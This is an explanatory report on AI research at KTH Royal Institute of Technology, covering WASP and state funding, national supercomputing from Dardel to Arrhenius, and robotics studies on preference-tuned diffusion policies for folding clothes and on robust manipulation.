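# AI research at KTH Royal Institute of Technology: funding, computing, robotics and trustworthy AI

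## How KTH's AI research is organised and funded

KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm is Sweden's largest technical university. Founded in 1827, it has about 650 tenured faculty members and 1,700 doctoral candidates, according to a slide presentation by Murray (2025) of KTH. Most of its artificial intelligence (AI) research is in four fields. One is robotics, perception and learning, which aims to build machines that see and handle objects. Another is speech, music and hearing, which includes systems that hold conversations. The others are machine learning, the study of the methods themselves, and control, the mathematics of steering a vehicle or a robot arm by constant feedback. The boundaries are loose, and the AI grant holders described below include a mathematician and a machine-design department.

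All four fields use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by hand. To build a speech recogniser this way, researchers feed a program recordings with known transcripts and adjust its internal numbers until its output matches the transcripts. The method works for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But it produces no rules that people can read, which is why researchers at KTH are interested in trustworthy AI, meaning AI for which there is evidence that it is reliable, safe, secure and explainable.

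A large part of the funding for AI research at KTH goes to salaries. A professor needs doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, each for several years, as well as computing time (KTH runs the supercomputer Dardel) and, in robotics, hardware. Grants range from half a million Swedish kronor (SEK) for a one-year seed project to several hundred million for a consortium of universities. The two main funders discussed below are a private foundation and the Swedish state.

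### WASP and the Wallenberg Foundation

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is the largest single research programme in Sweden. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (the Wallenberg Foundation) announced it in May 2015 as a programme in autonomous systems, which are machines, such as self-driving vehicles, that act without constant human direction. Linköping University hosts the programme, and KTH is one of six partner universities, along with Chalmers, Linköping, Lund, Umeå and Uppsala. *WASP Impact*, the programme's account of its first ten years, gives the original goals as 200 doctoral students and 16 recruited faculty, on a budget of SEK 1.8 billion.

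WASP added AI to its name when it expanded its research. The Wallenberg Foundation put SEK 1 billion into the expansion, and KTH professors led both parts of it, according to Electronic Specifier's *Billion investment in research on artificial intelligence*. Danica Kragic, a robotics researcher, led the larger part, on machine learning and explainable AI. Johan Håstad, a theoretical computer scientist, led the part on the mathematics behind AI. Kragic later chaired WASP's management group for machine learning, from 2018 to 2025, so KTH has helped run the programme as well as receiving funding from it.

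WASP's total budget was SEK 1.8 billion in 2015, 3 billion in 2017, 5.5 billion in 2019 and 6.5 billion in the spring of 2025. WASP now puts it at SEK 7.2 billion and expects to run until at least 2034. The Wallenberg Foundation gives 6.2 billion of the total, and the partner universities and Swedish industry supply the remaining billion.

The foundation's contribution alone is now SEK 6.2 billion, but KTH's page *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, WASP* still gives that figure as the programme's whole budget, with 4.9 billion from the foundation and an end date of 2031. The page appears to describe an earlier stage, since the 2019 figure of 5.5 billion plus a later grant of SEK 725 million, which extended the programme to 2031, comes to about 6.2 billion.

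### From a first appointment to a team

A research group in this system often begins with the recruitment of a faculty member. WASP's standard package pays the new faculty member's salary for four years, one or two doctoral students for four years each, and two postdoctoral researchers for two years each. This provides 12 to 16 person-years of work before the new faculty member wins any other grant. The universities fill the positions through open calls. WASP's management has set the profile in some calls and left more of the choice to the universities in others. It looks for people with international experience, because moving researchers within Sweden would not increase the national total. By May 2026, WASP had recruited 83 people this way, against a goal of 80.

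Bo Wahlberg, a professor of automatic control who represents WASP's activities at KTH, says the programme has mainly helped young assistant professors there, who can use the starting grants to go into new areas. The example in *WASP Impact* is KTH's Department of Intelligent Systems, whose work runs from theory to robotics, media processing and communications. A clearer example of what happens after the four years of funding comes from Uppsala, where WASP recruit Jens Sjölund used the package to set up a group at once and based later grant applications on its results. WASP counts 94 significant grants that its recruits, faculty and managers won on top of WASP money between 2016 and 2024. This count is only partly outside confirmation of quality, because it includes awards from the Wallenberg Foundation, which funds WASP, as well as from the European Research Council.

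Doctoral students are the larger part of the programme by headcount. WASP had admitted more than 740 by April 2025, and more than 180 had graduated. It aims for 600 doctorates in all, at least 150 of them in industry. The students come in under three arrangements:

- Academic students work full time at a university.
- Industrial students hold a job at a company and divide their time between it and a university.
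- Affiliated students have their funding from elsewhere but join the WASP graduate school on the same terms as the rest.

All of them take courses across the partner universities and go on study visits abroad. The only compulsory course covers the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. WASP shares the course with WASP-HS, a sister programme in the humanities and social sciences.

Lars Svensson's career shows how a WASP student can go from research to running a company. Svensson started at KTH in 2016 among the first WASP students, developed algorithms for planning the movements of self-driving cars and trucks in critical situations, and then spent an exchange period at Berkeley. In 2021 Svensson and two other WASP graduates applied to the Wallenberg Launchpad, a scheme for turning research into companies. Svensson now runs Nordic Forestry Automation. WASP chose the case for an alumni award,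 so it is not typical, but most of the programme's graduates go into industry and most stay in Sweden.

For established researchers, WASP funds larger projects called NESTs (Novelty, Excellence, Synergy and Teams), each addressing a question too broad for one group. In its latest call, WASP expects a team of three to five investigators, including a leader, preferably from different departments, with a plan for working together despite differences in location and expertise. In the first round, in 2021, more than 100 researchers submitted 35 applications. After international peer review, WASP funded nine projects, with up to SEK 20 million each over five years. It funded five more in a 2023 round on cybersecurity.

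Competition has since become harder in at least one part of the scheme. On 25 November 2026 WASP (2026) announced the results of a joint call with WISE, the Wallenberg Initiative Materials Science for Sustainability. Four of 43 applications succeeded, about 9 per cent, compared with a quarter in 2021. The four projects share SEK 95.3 million, with each programme contributing about half. KTH mathematician Martina Scolamiero heads the WASP side of a project on hydrogen sensors, with Zhen Zhang of Uppsala University on the materials side. The project covers work from the sensing material to a system that detects leaks automatically.

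A second set of awards followed within days, when WASP gave SEK 140 million to seven projects under the name NEST Futures, as reported in Techkoll's *WASP satsar 140 miljoner kronor på sju forskningsprojekt* (2026). The call's topics included AI that has physics or theory built into it and the next generation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The projects start in January 2027 at the earliest. KTH staff could apply, but Techkoll does not break down the winners by university.

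Finally, WASP funds places to test research, which it calls research arenas. A company typically leads each arena, and other companies and academics contribute problems, data and equipment. Four are active, in public safety, media and language, operational data, and robotics. The robotics arena is at ABB's research site in Västerås, where academics can work with industrial robots and a mobile machine with an arm, or use a virtual copy of the laboratory. This is useful to university groups because a robot that works in their own lab may fail in a factory, and few departments have a factory floor to test on.

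### KTH's share

KTH's share of WASP's budget and recruitments is hard to determine. WASP gives both as national totals, and KTH's page on the programme has no figure for the university's part. *WASP Impact* compares the universities by the number of academic doctoral students they have admitted, but only in a bar chart.

Other evidence of KTH's share of WASP is limited. Four of the 28 projects in the first joint call with WISE, in 2023, were from KTH, according to KTH (2023). In the 2026 round, a KTH researcher was the WASP lead on one of four projects. These calls are a poor guide to KTH's share of the whole programme because the numbers are small and the calls combine AI with materials science, while WASP also covers robotics, software and control. Annika Borgenstam, a vice president of KTH who sits on WASP's board, calls the programme very important for the university's position in autonomous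 systems, above all because it allows KTH to hire young researchers. She is probably right, but she is involved in the programme and her assessment doesn't include a funding figure.

### One foundation and its industrial ties

The Wallenberg Foundation provides about 86 per cent of WASP's money. What Swedish AI researchers can study on a large scale, and for how long, therefore depends heavily on one private donor. The foundation belongs to a group with large interests in Swedish industry, and WASP's board includes company representatives as well as senior managers from the partner universities.

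Ericsson, Saab and AstraZeneca are among the seven enterprises with the most industrial doctoral students in WASP. Together with the bank SEB and the holding company Wallenberg Investments, they also founded Sferical AI, which supplies its partner companies with computing capacity for AI (*Sovereign AI compute for the next industrial chapter*, 2026). Sferical AI has no stated role in WASP. The overlap is evidence of shared interests, not of influence over who gets a grant, but it makes the concern about companies steering research more than theoretical. Petter Bedoire, Saab's chief technology officer, explicitly values WASP for keeping Saab at the front of defence technology. Research that has no company behind it, or that produces awkward results for companies, lacks such an advocate.

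Several points count against this. WASP selects its research projects in open competition and sent the first NEST applications to international reviewers. Only a quarter of the doctorates it aims for are industrial. Of the 2,242 publications it counts for 2016 to 2023, three quarters have no co-author from industry. Salla Franzén, an investment manager at Navigare Ventures, argues that the academic goal of publishing can coexist with industry's wish to turn results into products, and that companies backed the programme early because it took their needs into account from the start. WASP says its money has brought more exchange between research areas in software, where Robert Feldt chairs the management group, than traditional government funding did.

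Those points address the fear that companies dictate individual projects fairly well, but they are less relevant to who chooses the fields. The grant of SEK 725 million, for example, came with a special focus on cybersecurity. That may well have been a good choice, but peer reviewers judge the applications within a field and have no say over whether the field gets a call. The evidence also comes from WASP's own anniversary publication, which was written by people in the programme and includes testimonials from its beneficiaries. It shows what WASP has paid for, but it cannot show what Swedish AI research would have looked like if the same money had gone through a public research council.

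Universities are among the co-funders who supply the remaining billion. Helena Lindgren, a professor at Umeå, mentions the matching funds that the department there needed to manage its higher staffing costs. A private grant on these terms also directs some of a university's own budget towards the donor's chosen area.

### Digital Futures and smaller grants

For smaller and earlier-stage projects that don't need a five-year team, KTH has Digital Futures, a research centre it founded in 2020 with Stockholm University and RISE, Sweden's state research institute. The centre receives state money through Sweden's strategic research areas, a national scheme that gives chosen fields long-term support.

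The seed grant is the simplest of Digital Futures' funding instruments. In 2026 the centre picked seven projects and gave each SEK 500,000 for the period from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. The topics include AI security as well as AI in health and environmental sensing. The grants are meant to strengthen the centre's working groups, and their size suits that purpose. Each pays for part of one person's time for the year, whereas a NEST receives SEK 20 million, forty times as much. A seed grant can produce a pilot study, or a partnership between a KTH group and one at RISE, that later supports a bigger application.

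The other grants are for specific purposes. In October 2026 Digital Futures funded eight "research pairs" and opened two calls, one for doctoral students to spend time at Imperial College London and one for proof-of-concept work, in which researchers test whether a result could have a practical use. The centre also pays for postdoctoral fellows. One of them, Yunfan Gao, came to KTH after a doctorate at Freiburg, and Digital Futures names Kragic as main supervisor and Florian Pokorny as co-supervisor. One robotics group may well include a WASP recruit, a Digital Futures fellow and an industrial doctoral student, each funded for a different length of time.

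Contacts also matter, though less than salaries. In October 2026 Sweden got a unit in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of leading machine learning researchers. Alexandre Proutiere, a professor of decision and control at KTH, is one of the unit's leaders. In ELLIS's *Sweden gains a new AI unit in leading European network*, he says the unit aims to connect Sweden with Europe's best expertise in research, training, industry and entrepreneurship, and to strengthen links among AI groups within the country.

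### The state's clusters of excellence

The biggest change in KTH's position came on 2 December 2026, when two state bodies chose five "clusters of excellence" to fund from 2027 to 2031. The two were Vinnova, the innovation agency, and the Swedish Research Council, the state's main funder of basic research. Each cluster is a consortium of universities and companies that is meant to become one of the five best in the world in its field. KTH leads the cluster called Situated Artificial Intelligence. According to Stockholm University's *Stockholms universitet med i två excellenskluster* (2026), its task is to develop AI systems that are more reliable, use less energy and suit real conditions better.

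KTH is also a partner in at least three of the others. Two are only loosely related to AI. Mastering Light works on light-based technology that may, among other things, cut the energy use of AI computers, and ImmunoGen Sweden works on vaccines and biological medicines. The third, Robotics Institute of Sweden, is much closer to KTH's core work. Its leader, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, sees the central problem as the inability of robots that have learned from data to detect when they are wrong. According to Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026), the cluster is to build robots that detect when something is about to fail and recover from it, and to test them in underground mines, dense forests and working construction sites.

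Published figures for the clusters' funding differ. Stockholm University puts the Research Council's share at SEK 394 to 425 million per cluster and says that Vinnova may add up to 75 per cent of that amount, for a total of 700 million. *Fotonik, robotik och AI bland klustren i ny miljardsatsning* (2026), in the trade publication Evertiq, reports the same division, citing a Vinnova press release. Linköping University gives SEK 425 million as the two agencies' combined contribution, with a possible five-year extension.

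The first version is more credible because it comes from one of the two funders. Linköping's figure equals the top of the Research Council's range, so the university most likely reported the council's grant and credited it to both funders. Adding 75 per cent to the council's grants gives totals between about SEK 690 million and 744 million, so the first version's 700 million must be either a ceiling or a round number. For KTH, only the council's part, between SEK 394 million and 425 million for Situated Artificial Intelligence, is a firm grant, while Vinnova's part is a possibility.

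The firm part of the cluster money alone comes to around SEK 80 million a year over five years. WASP's SEK 7.2 billion, spread evenly from 2015 to 2034, averages 360 million a year for the whole country. KTH has to share the cluster money with its partners, including Linköping, but this is the first KTH-led AI effort in this account with public funding on a scale comparable with Wallenberg money. That partly answers the concern about a single donor.

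Planning for the clusters began with small grants. The Swedish Research Council approved 40 of 191 applications, at SEK 1.2 million each, according to its *Network grant for planning future excellence clusters for groundbreaking technologies* (2025). KTH won eight, tying with Lund for the most of any university. Vinnova also funded feasibility studies, including BRIGHTER, on autonomous systems that combine AI with physical machinery. KTH's machine-design department coordinated BRIGHTER from October 2025 to March 2026 with SEK 1.5 million. According to Vinnova's *BRIGHTER* (2025), the project was to end with a full cluster proposal in 2026. Another planning project, AnthroTech, joined KTH with RISE, Stockholm University and Uppsala University. RISE says the project's purpose was also to prepare a large application later.

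It is not clear whether AnthroTech or BRIGHTER grew into the winning cluster, Situated Artificial Intelligence. The list of participants in Vinnova's *Project conference November 25* (2025) has several KTH projects on AI, among them BRIGHTER under Martin Törngren, "Frontiers in AI reasoning and applications" under Proutiere, and a project on culture and sustainable AI under Andre Holzapfel. None has the cluster's name, but that proves little because applicants had months to merge and rename their plans. AnthroTech is perhaps the nearest in spirit, because it starts from the idea that some qualities of a technology emerge only through interaction in real contexts, which is close to what "situated" means. BRIGHTER is near in a different way, because it concerns machines that act in the physical world.

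## Getting computing time on Dardel and its successor

Training an AI model takes many simple calculations, and graphics processors (GPUs) speed it up by doing many of them at once. A KTH group that needs more GPUs than its lab has can apply for time on a shared national machine. The National Academic Infrastructure for Supercomputing in Sweden (NAISS), which Linköping University hosts and the Swedish Research Council funds, decides who gets that time. One of its machines, Dardel, is on KTH's campus at PDC, the university's centre for high-performance computing. NAISS plans to shut Dardel down on 31 December 2026 and move its users to Arrhenius, a larger machine in Linköping.

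### What Dardel consists of

Dardel is a Cray EX supercomputer from the US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). PDC installed it in stages between 2021 and 2023. It consists of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that many can work on one problem. Most nodes have only ordinary processors (CPUs) and suit simulations of molecules or airflow. A smaller partition has four AMD MI250X GPUs in each node. In 2025 PDC added a few nodes with NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine a GPU and a CPU.

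| Partition | Nodes | Processors | LINPACK speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dardel, CPU | 1,278 | 2,556 AMD EPYC | 5.06 |
| Dardel, AMD GPU | 62 | 248 MI250X | 8.26 |
| Dardel, Grace Hopper | 8 | 32 GH200 | – |
| Arrhenius, GPU | 382 | 1,528 GH200 | 66.8 |

LINPACK is a standard test in which a machine solves linear equations, and a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. PDC's *About the Dardel system* lists Dardel's two results as current but doesn't date them. The GPU result probably predates the partition's growth to its present size, because EXCELLERAT, a European project on engineering software, lists the same 8.26 petaflops for only 56 nodes.

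NAISS's predecessor, SNIC, provided most of the money for Dardel. It invested around SEK 100 million and agreed to cover running costs for at least five years, according to PDC's *New supercomputer coming to KTH!* (2021). SNIC needed a general research machine to replace its flagship, Beskow, and AI was only one of the uses. Electronic Specifier's *Dardel HPE Cray XE supercomputer coming to KTH* pointed out that Dardel has the same kind of architecture as LUMI, a much larger European machine in Finland. Swedish researchers have a share of LUMI, so a group that adapts its code to Dardel can also run it on LUMI when it needs more capacity.

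### Applying for time

NAISS sorts requests into three sizes. For a Small allocation, a new applicant needs little more than a project title and a quick eligibility check, and usually gets an answer within one working day. Medium proposals go through a technical evaluation of whether the project will use the machine efficiently. Large proposals also need scientific review by outside experts and a member of the allocations committee.

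Applicants for a Medium allocation must be at least assistant professors in Swedish academia, so doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers work on a project that someone more senior has applied for. A Large applicant must also hold a post of at least 60 per cent at a recognised Swedish institution and have led a Medium or similar project. NAISS capped requests for the first time in the spring 2026 Large round, the last to include Dardel. It wants its biggest users to apply to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, instead.

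Outright refusal is fairly rare. NAISS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 3,352 approved proposals and 505 denied ones. More often, groups get less time than they asked for, because the committee prefers trimming sound proposals to rejecting them. Researchers requested 82 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) and got 49 million, or 60 per cent. The report's text gives 82 million as the amount delivered, but the use it lists by field adds up to 49 million, so 82 million is almost certainly the demand. Both numbers also look like monthly averages, since Dardel's CPU cores alone could supply 1.4 billion core-hours in a year. Computer and information sciences used more than any other field, which NAISS attributes to applied AI projects.

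Companies apply in a separate round, which is open only to projects already agreed with PDC's business unit. PDC has set aside 284 of the CPU nodes, more than a fifth, for industrial and business research. Its partners include the truck maker Scania. In late November 2026, the business round was the only one still open for Dardel's CPU and AMD partitions.

The Grace Hopper nodes have stricter rules. In *Dardel-GH @ PDC (Compute resource)*, NAISS restricts them to Medium projects, gives priority to code that doesn't run on Dardel's AMD processors, and advertises 20,000 GPU hours a month. PDC keeps one of the eight nodes as a login node, where users prepare their jobs, according to Svensson in *NAISS System News*. The other seven, with four GPUs each, supply 20,160 GPU hours in a 30-day month (7 × 4 × 720), close to the advertised figure.

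That still assumes the nodes never stop. On 24 November 2026, for example, PDC halted jobs on Dardel for most of a working day to repair the cooling system. Even the full 20,000 hours would keep only about 28 GPUs busy around the clock, shared among all the Medium projects in the country that need them.

### AMD processors and Berzelius

PDC bought the Grace Hopper nodes because much AI software uses CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its own GPUs, and CUDA programs do not run directly on AMD GPUs. PyTorch, the most common toolkit for training neural networks, has a version for AMD, so a group that uses only its standard functions may have little to change. Research code is harder to move because it often depends on add-ons written only for CUDA.

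PDC arranged a week in which specialists from HPE and AMD adapted local code to the MI250X. That works for programs that KTH groups maintain themselves, but is less useful for those they have downloaded from elsewhere. According to Svensson, many researchers asked for NVIDIA nodes to run CUDA-only applications.

AI groups at KTH can also use Berzelius, an NVIDIA machine in Linköping that the Wallenberg Foundation paid for. Olov Andersson, who leads a new robotics group at KTH with five WASP-funded researchers, had a project on it from March to October 2026. In *Embodied AI for Autonomous Robots*, he describes the project's aim as adapting large pre-trained models, trained mostly on text and images from the internet, to the three-dimensional sensor data of a moving robot. The group planned to test the results on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

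Such a group has good reason to choose Berzelius. Pre-trained models usually come with code tested on NVIDIA hardware, and a group with Wallenberg money can get access. NAISS (2025) expects AI researchers with the foundation's support to keep that access after the older national systems have closed. The same donor pays for both these researchers' staff and their computer, so they depend on the foundation more than WASP's budget alone would suggest.

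### The move to Arrhenius

Arrhenius passed its acceptance test in April 2026 and opened to its first regular users in June. By its inauguration on 8 September, it ranked 42nd among the world's fastest computers, according to Nilsson's *En av världens snabbaste datorer invigs i Linköping* (2026). According to NAISS's *Arrhenius*, the GPU partition is about seven times as fast as Dardel. Dividing Arrhenius's 66.8 petaflops by Dardel's published 8.26 gives about eight, but if the Dardel figure covers only 56 of its current 62 nodes, scaling it to all 62 gives about seven.

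Dardel's projects are the last to move. According to NAISS's *Migration guide*, a project that runs past the shutdown date automatically gets an allocation on Arrhenius. NAISS scales these allocations to fit all the projects from Dardel and two other retiring machines, Tetralith and Alvis. Researchers have to test their programs on the new hardware and also transfer their data, because Dardel and Arrhenius share no file storage. Dardel was still running jobs in late November, which left about a month for any remaining work.

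Most AI groups clearly benefit from the change, because they get far more GPUs, all from NVIDIA, and no longer have to compete for a handful of Grace Hopper nodes. Groups that spent months adapting code to AMD GPUs will have to redo some of that work. The number of CPU cores falls from Dardel's 163,584 to 54,272, though the new cores are faster. NAISS has warned that traditional in-house programs may eventually become unusable if nobody adapts them to GPUs.

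Swedish researchers will share Arrhenius with researchers from the rest of Europe. EuroHPC pays 35 per cent of the operating costs and offers time on the machine through its own calls, which are also open to KTH groups.

NAISS is also buying a computer purely for AI as part of Mimer, a European-funded support centre, and was aiming to install it towards the end of 2026. According to RISE's *Sweden AI Factory and NVIDIA Collaborate to Shape the Future*, access will be free for academia, start-ups, smaller firms and the public sector. Meanwhile, Mimer's staff have secured 300,000 GPU hours for Swedish projects on other European systems, as many as Dardel's Grace Hopper nodes could supply in 15 months.

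### What stays at KTH

PDC will not get another national flagship system. In PDC's *Editorial*, Patrick Norman writes that PDC will keep running large computing and storage systems for KTH and its partners, along with smaller machines for preparing software. PDC now belongs to the KTH Center for Scientific Computing (KCSC), which the university's president set up in November 2025 with Norman as director. KTH will give the new centre the contributions it used to make to SNIC. KCSC's news up to mid-November 2026 includes no announcement of a successor to Dardel, so it is unclear how large PDC's systems will be in 2027.

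Norman's *Introducing the New KTH Center for Scientific Computing (KCSC)* names three programs as the centre's foundation: GROMACS for molecular motion, VeloxChem for quantum chemistry and Neko for fluid flow. All three come from KTH and serve researchers well beyond it. AI is not the centre's main interest, but an AI group may still benefit from having supercomputing specialists on campus. For large amounts of GPU time, it will have to look to Linköping or further away.

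KTH may get some access to computing through industry. On 15 June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding, in effect a letter of intent, with the telecommunications company Telia and the New York asset manager Brookfield. The memorandum covers "sovereign" AI, meaning services that a country can run without depending on foreign providers. Brookfield has said it plans to invest up to SEK 95 billion in Swedish AI infrastructure, and Telia's subsidiary Cygate is to operate services on it. KTH would contribute software and research, and the partners will look into an AI test bed at the university.

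KTH (2026) announced that the test bed could give researchers greater access to the latest AI technology. The announcement does not specify how many processors or hours they would get, or when. Brookfield's SEK 95 billion plan covers the whole country, so we can infer little from it about what a KTH group could use. The agreement is a reason to watch for a contract, but researchers at KTH cannot plan experiments around it yet.

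### How far this is from frontier training

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the US company Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The time the Swedish machines would need to perform 10²⁶ operations depends on the number of processors, their peak speed and the share of that peak a real training run achieves, assumed here to be 40 per cent.

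AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion operations a second in half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That is four times the 95.7 trillion PDC lists for the more exact arithmetic used in simulations. For the GH200, NAISS gives 990 trillion in half precision. The sums are then:

- Dardel: 248 × 383 trillion × 0.4 is about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 83 years.
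- Arrhenius: 1,528 × 990 trillion × 0.4 is about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the same job takes a little over 5 years.

Both times would be longer if the project had to share the GPUs or if anything broke. But 10²⁶ is an upper limit for most of the models, and many used considerably less, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A model that took a tenth as much would occupy Arrhenius for about six months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, where the GH200's peak is twice as high, could halve that time. So the hardware could in principle train a fairly large model from scratch, but only if NAISS turned away most of its other users for months, which is hard to imagine under its present rules. NAISS's leadership said in December 2025 that Sweden had fallen far behind several of its neighbours in computing and AI investment. These estimates give that claim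 some support, though NAISS's leadership has an interest in making it.

Much academic AI research needs far less computation than this. Andersson's project starts from models that others have already trained, and adapting one takes a small fraction of the original computation. Tommy Löfstedt's group at Umeå University, which works on medical images among other things, trains the same model with different settings, perhaps 10,000 times or more. One node per model is generally enough. A node with four GH200s, running for a day at 40 per cent of its peak, does about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a millionth of the 10²⁶. The group had a Medium allocation on Alvis and only occasionally reached its limit, though Löfstedt was thinking of applying for a Large one.

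## Training robots to handle objects and hold conversations

For a robotics group, data can be harder to get than computing time. Language models learn from existing text, but there are few recordings of robots folding shirts, and simulators still reproduce cloth poorly. Danica Kragic's lab at KTH faces this shortage in its long-term aim of building a robot that can help in an ordinary home, where tasks keep changing and many objects are soft.

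Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, three for each. But a shirt can crumple and fold in practically unlimited ways, so no short list of numbers describes its shape, and nobody can write a complete set of rules for handling it. People also disagree about how to fold clothes. In the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Robots interacting with people*, Kragic points out that one person wants a garment folded as small as possible and another wants no creases.

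The lab develops methods for training robots that are already on the market. It is looking for companies to test the results, such as firms that receive bags of used clothes for resale. Long-term grants pay for much of this work. KTH's *Interaction and Robotics Lab* lists a Wallenberg grant that began in 2014, a Swedish Research Council professorship that runs to 2030, and a €2.4 million European Research Council grant, which ended in 2025, for work on handling rigid and soft objects with two arms.

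### From a demonstration to a movement

Training starts with a person showing the robot what to do. Sometimes the person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record force and position. In teleoperation, the person instead wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms with hand controllers.

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) used teleoperation to teach two small robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. The average demonstration lasted 24 to 29 seconds, depending on the garment. For each demonstration, they recorded the camera images, the state of the arms and the operator's movements.

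The next step is to fit a policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A simple approach trains a network to output the average of what people did in similar situations. This goes wrong when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the demonstrators start with the left sleeve and half with the right, the average movement reaches for the middle of the shirt. A diffusion policy avoids this problem by learning the range of demonstrated movements and producing one of them.

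In training, the program takes a real movement A₀, which is a short sequence of arm commands, together with the camera images O from that moment. It adds random noise ε, in an amount that depends on a step number k. The network receives the noisy movement, the images and k, and outputs a guess ε̂ at the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that guess, averaged over many demonstrations and steps:

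L = ‖ε − ε̂(O, A₀ + ε, k)‖²

To produce a movement, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time:

Aₖ₋₁ = αₖ(Aₖ − γₖ ε̂(O, Aₖ, k)) + zₖ

Here αₖ and γₖ follow a fixed schedule and set how much noise each step removes, and zₖ is a small amount of fresh noise. The last step leaves a movement that fits the current images.

A slightly misplaced grip can leave the cloth in a state that no demonstration covers, which is likely to make the next movement worse. To counter this, the researchers ran partly trained policies, let a person take over when needed, and added the corrections to the training data. For each folding style they used 40 ordinary demonstrations and 20 such takeovers, less than half an hour of recorded movement in all.

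### Adjusting the policy to a preference

Suppose a robot already folds trousers one way, but its owner prefers another. Moletta and colleagues compared four methods for teaching the robot the preferred style. All four start from the existing "reference" policy, because training a new policy on the new demonstrations alone would waste what the robot has learned. The methods use demonstrations of both the preferred style and a style the owner doesn't want.

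The methods share one quantity. For any demonstration, let e be the new policy's squared error in guessing the noise and r the reference policy's error on the same example. The gain g = r − e is positive when the new policy reproduces that demonstration better than the reference does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models, takes one preferred demonstration (+) and one rejected demonstration (−) at a time. Its usual objective is to reduce

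L = −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the policy improves on the preferred style relative to the rejected one. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) uses the same comparison, but sets each preferred demonstration against all the rejected ones in the batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike.

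Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It labels each demonstration q = +1 if preferred and q = −1 if rejected, and reduces

L = −σ(q(βg − Q))

where Q is a baseline that stabilises training. The paper's own method, RKO, adds a weight s to each demonstration in the batch:

L = −Σ s σ(q(βg − Q)) / Σ s

The weight is larger for a preferred demonstration that closely resembles a rejected one, and for a rejected demonstration that resembles many preferred ones. Training therefore focuses on the cases that are hardest to tell apart, such as two folding styles that begin with nearly the same grasp. The paper prints r and e in the opposite order for KTO and RKO. As printed, the formulas would train the policy to get worse at the preferred folds, so the order is almost certainly a mistake.

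The experiment had nine tasks: three folding styles for each of the three garments. For each task, the preference methods had 60 preferred demonstrations, 60 rejected ones, and a reference policy trained on 100 demonstrations of the remaining style. The baseline was a plain diffusion policy trained only on preferred demonstrations. The researchers ran each policy ten times per task on the real robots, giving partial credit for every correct pick and place and a score of 1 for a complete fold. The scores below are averages over the three styles and include partial credit, so they are not success rates.

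| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO was the only method that beat plain diffusion on all nine tasks. DPO did worse than plain diffusion on four of them, so using preferences does not always help. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts RKO's overall lead over plain diffusion at nearly three standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but its lead over KTO could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' statistical test, which counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, RKO had an 87 per cent probability of being better than plain diffusion on trousers, but only 70 per cent on sleeves.

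The comparison is slightly uneven because the preference methods could draw on 160 demonstrations that the baseline lacked, although the baseline did start from a policy trained on another folding task. The takeovers, a third of the preferred data, also came from running each policy separately. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reusing old demonstrations helps than that the preference methods learn more from the same demonstrations. Reuse is still useful because anyone who has already taught a robot one folding style will have old demonstrations. But RKO also needs a reasonable number of new ones. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold, it did worst of all the methods.

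Most failures happened when the arms or the garment ended up in a position unlike anything in the training data, often after a wrong first move or with the gripper at a bad angle. They were more common in tasks that needed both arms.

### When the camera or the table changes

Moletta and colleagues varied the garment's position only slightly between runs. A robot in a home would face larger changes. In *PALM*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect the handling of rigid objects. The group, which includes Kragic and Florian Pokorny, started with behaviour cloning, a simpler kind of policy that maps images directly to movements. They trained the policy on four simulated tasks, with one fixed camera and 200 or 300 demonstrations per task.

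In familiar conditions the policy succeeded 52 per cent of the time. Placing objects outside the part of the table used in training cut that rate by 40 per cent, rotating the camera by up to 30 degrees cut it by 61 per cent, and switching to a different make of robot arm cut it by 79 per cent. Yet the movement needed near the object hardly changes. Picking up a cube on the left of a table is much like picking it up on the right, but the network receives a very different image and set of arm coordinates.

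PALM (Perception Alignment for Local Manipulation) makes these inputs look alike again. The robot first uses a simple calculation to move its gripper close to the object, then a learned policy controls the precise movements. The policy receives only a small part of the image centred on the gripper, with coloured lines marking the gripper's orientation. The researchers also removed the gripper's horizontal position from the numerical inputs and expressed its rotation relative to the camera.

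With these changes, the average loss in unfamiliar conditions fell from 71 per cent to 8 per cent, while success in familiar conditions rose to 72 per cent. The best competing method had a loss of 45 per cent. The loss was 52 per cent without the cropped image and 41 per cent without the changes to the numerical inputs.

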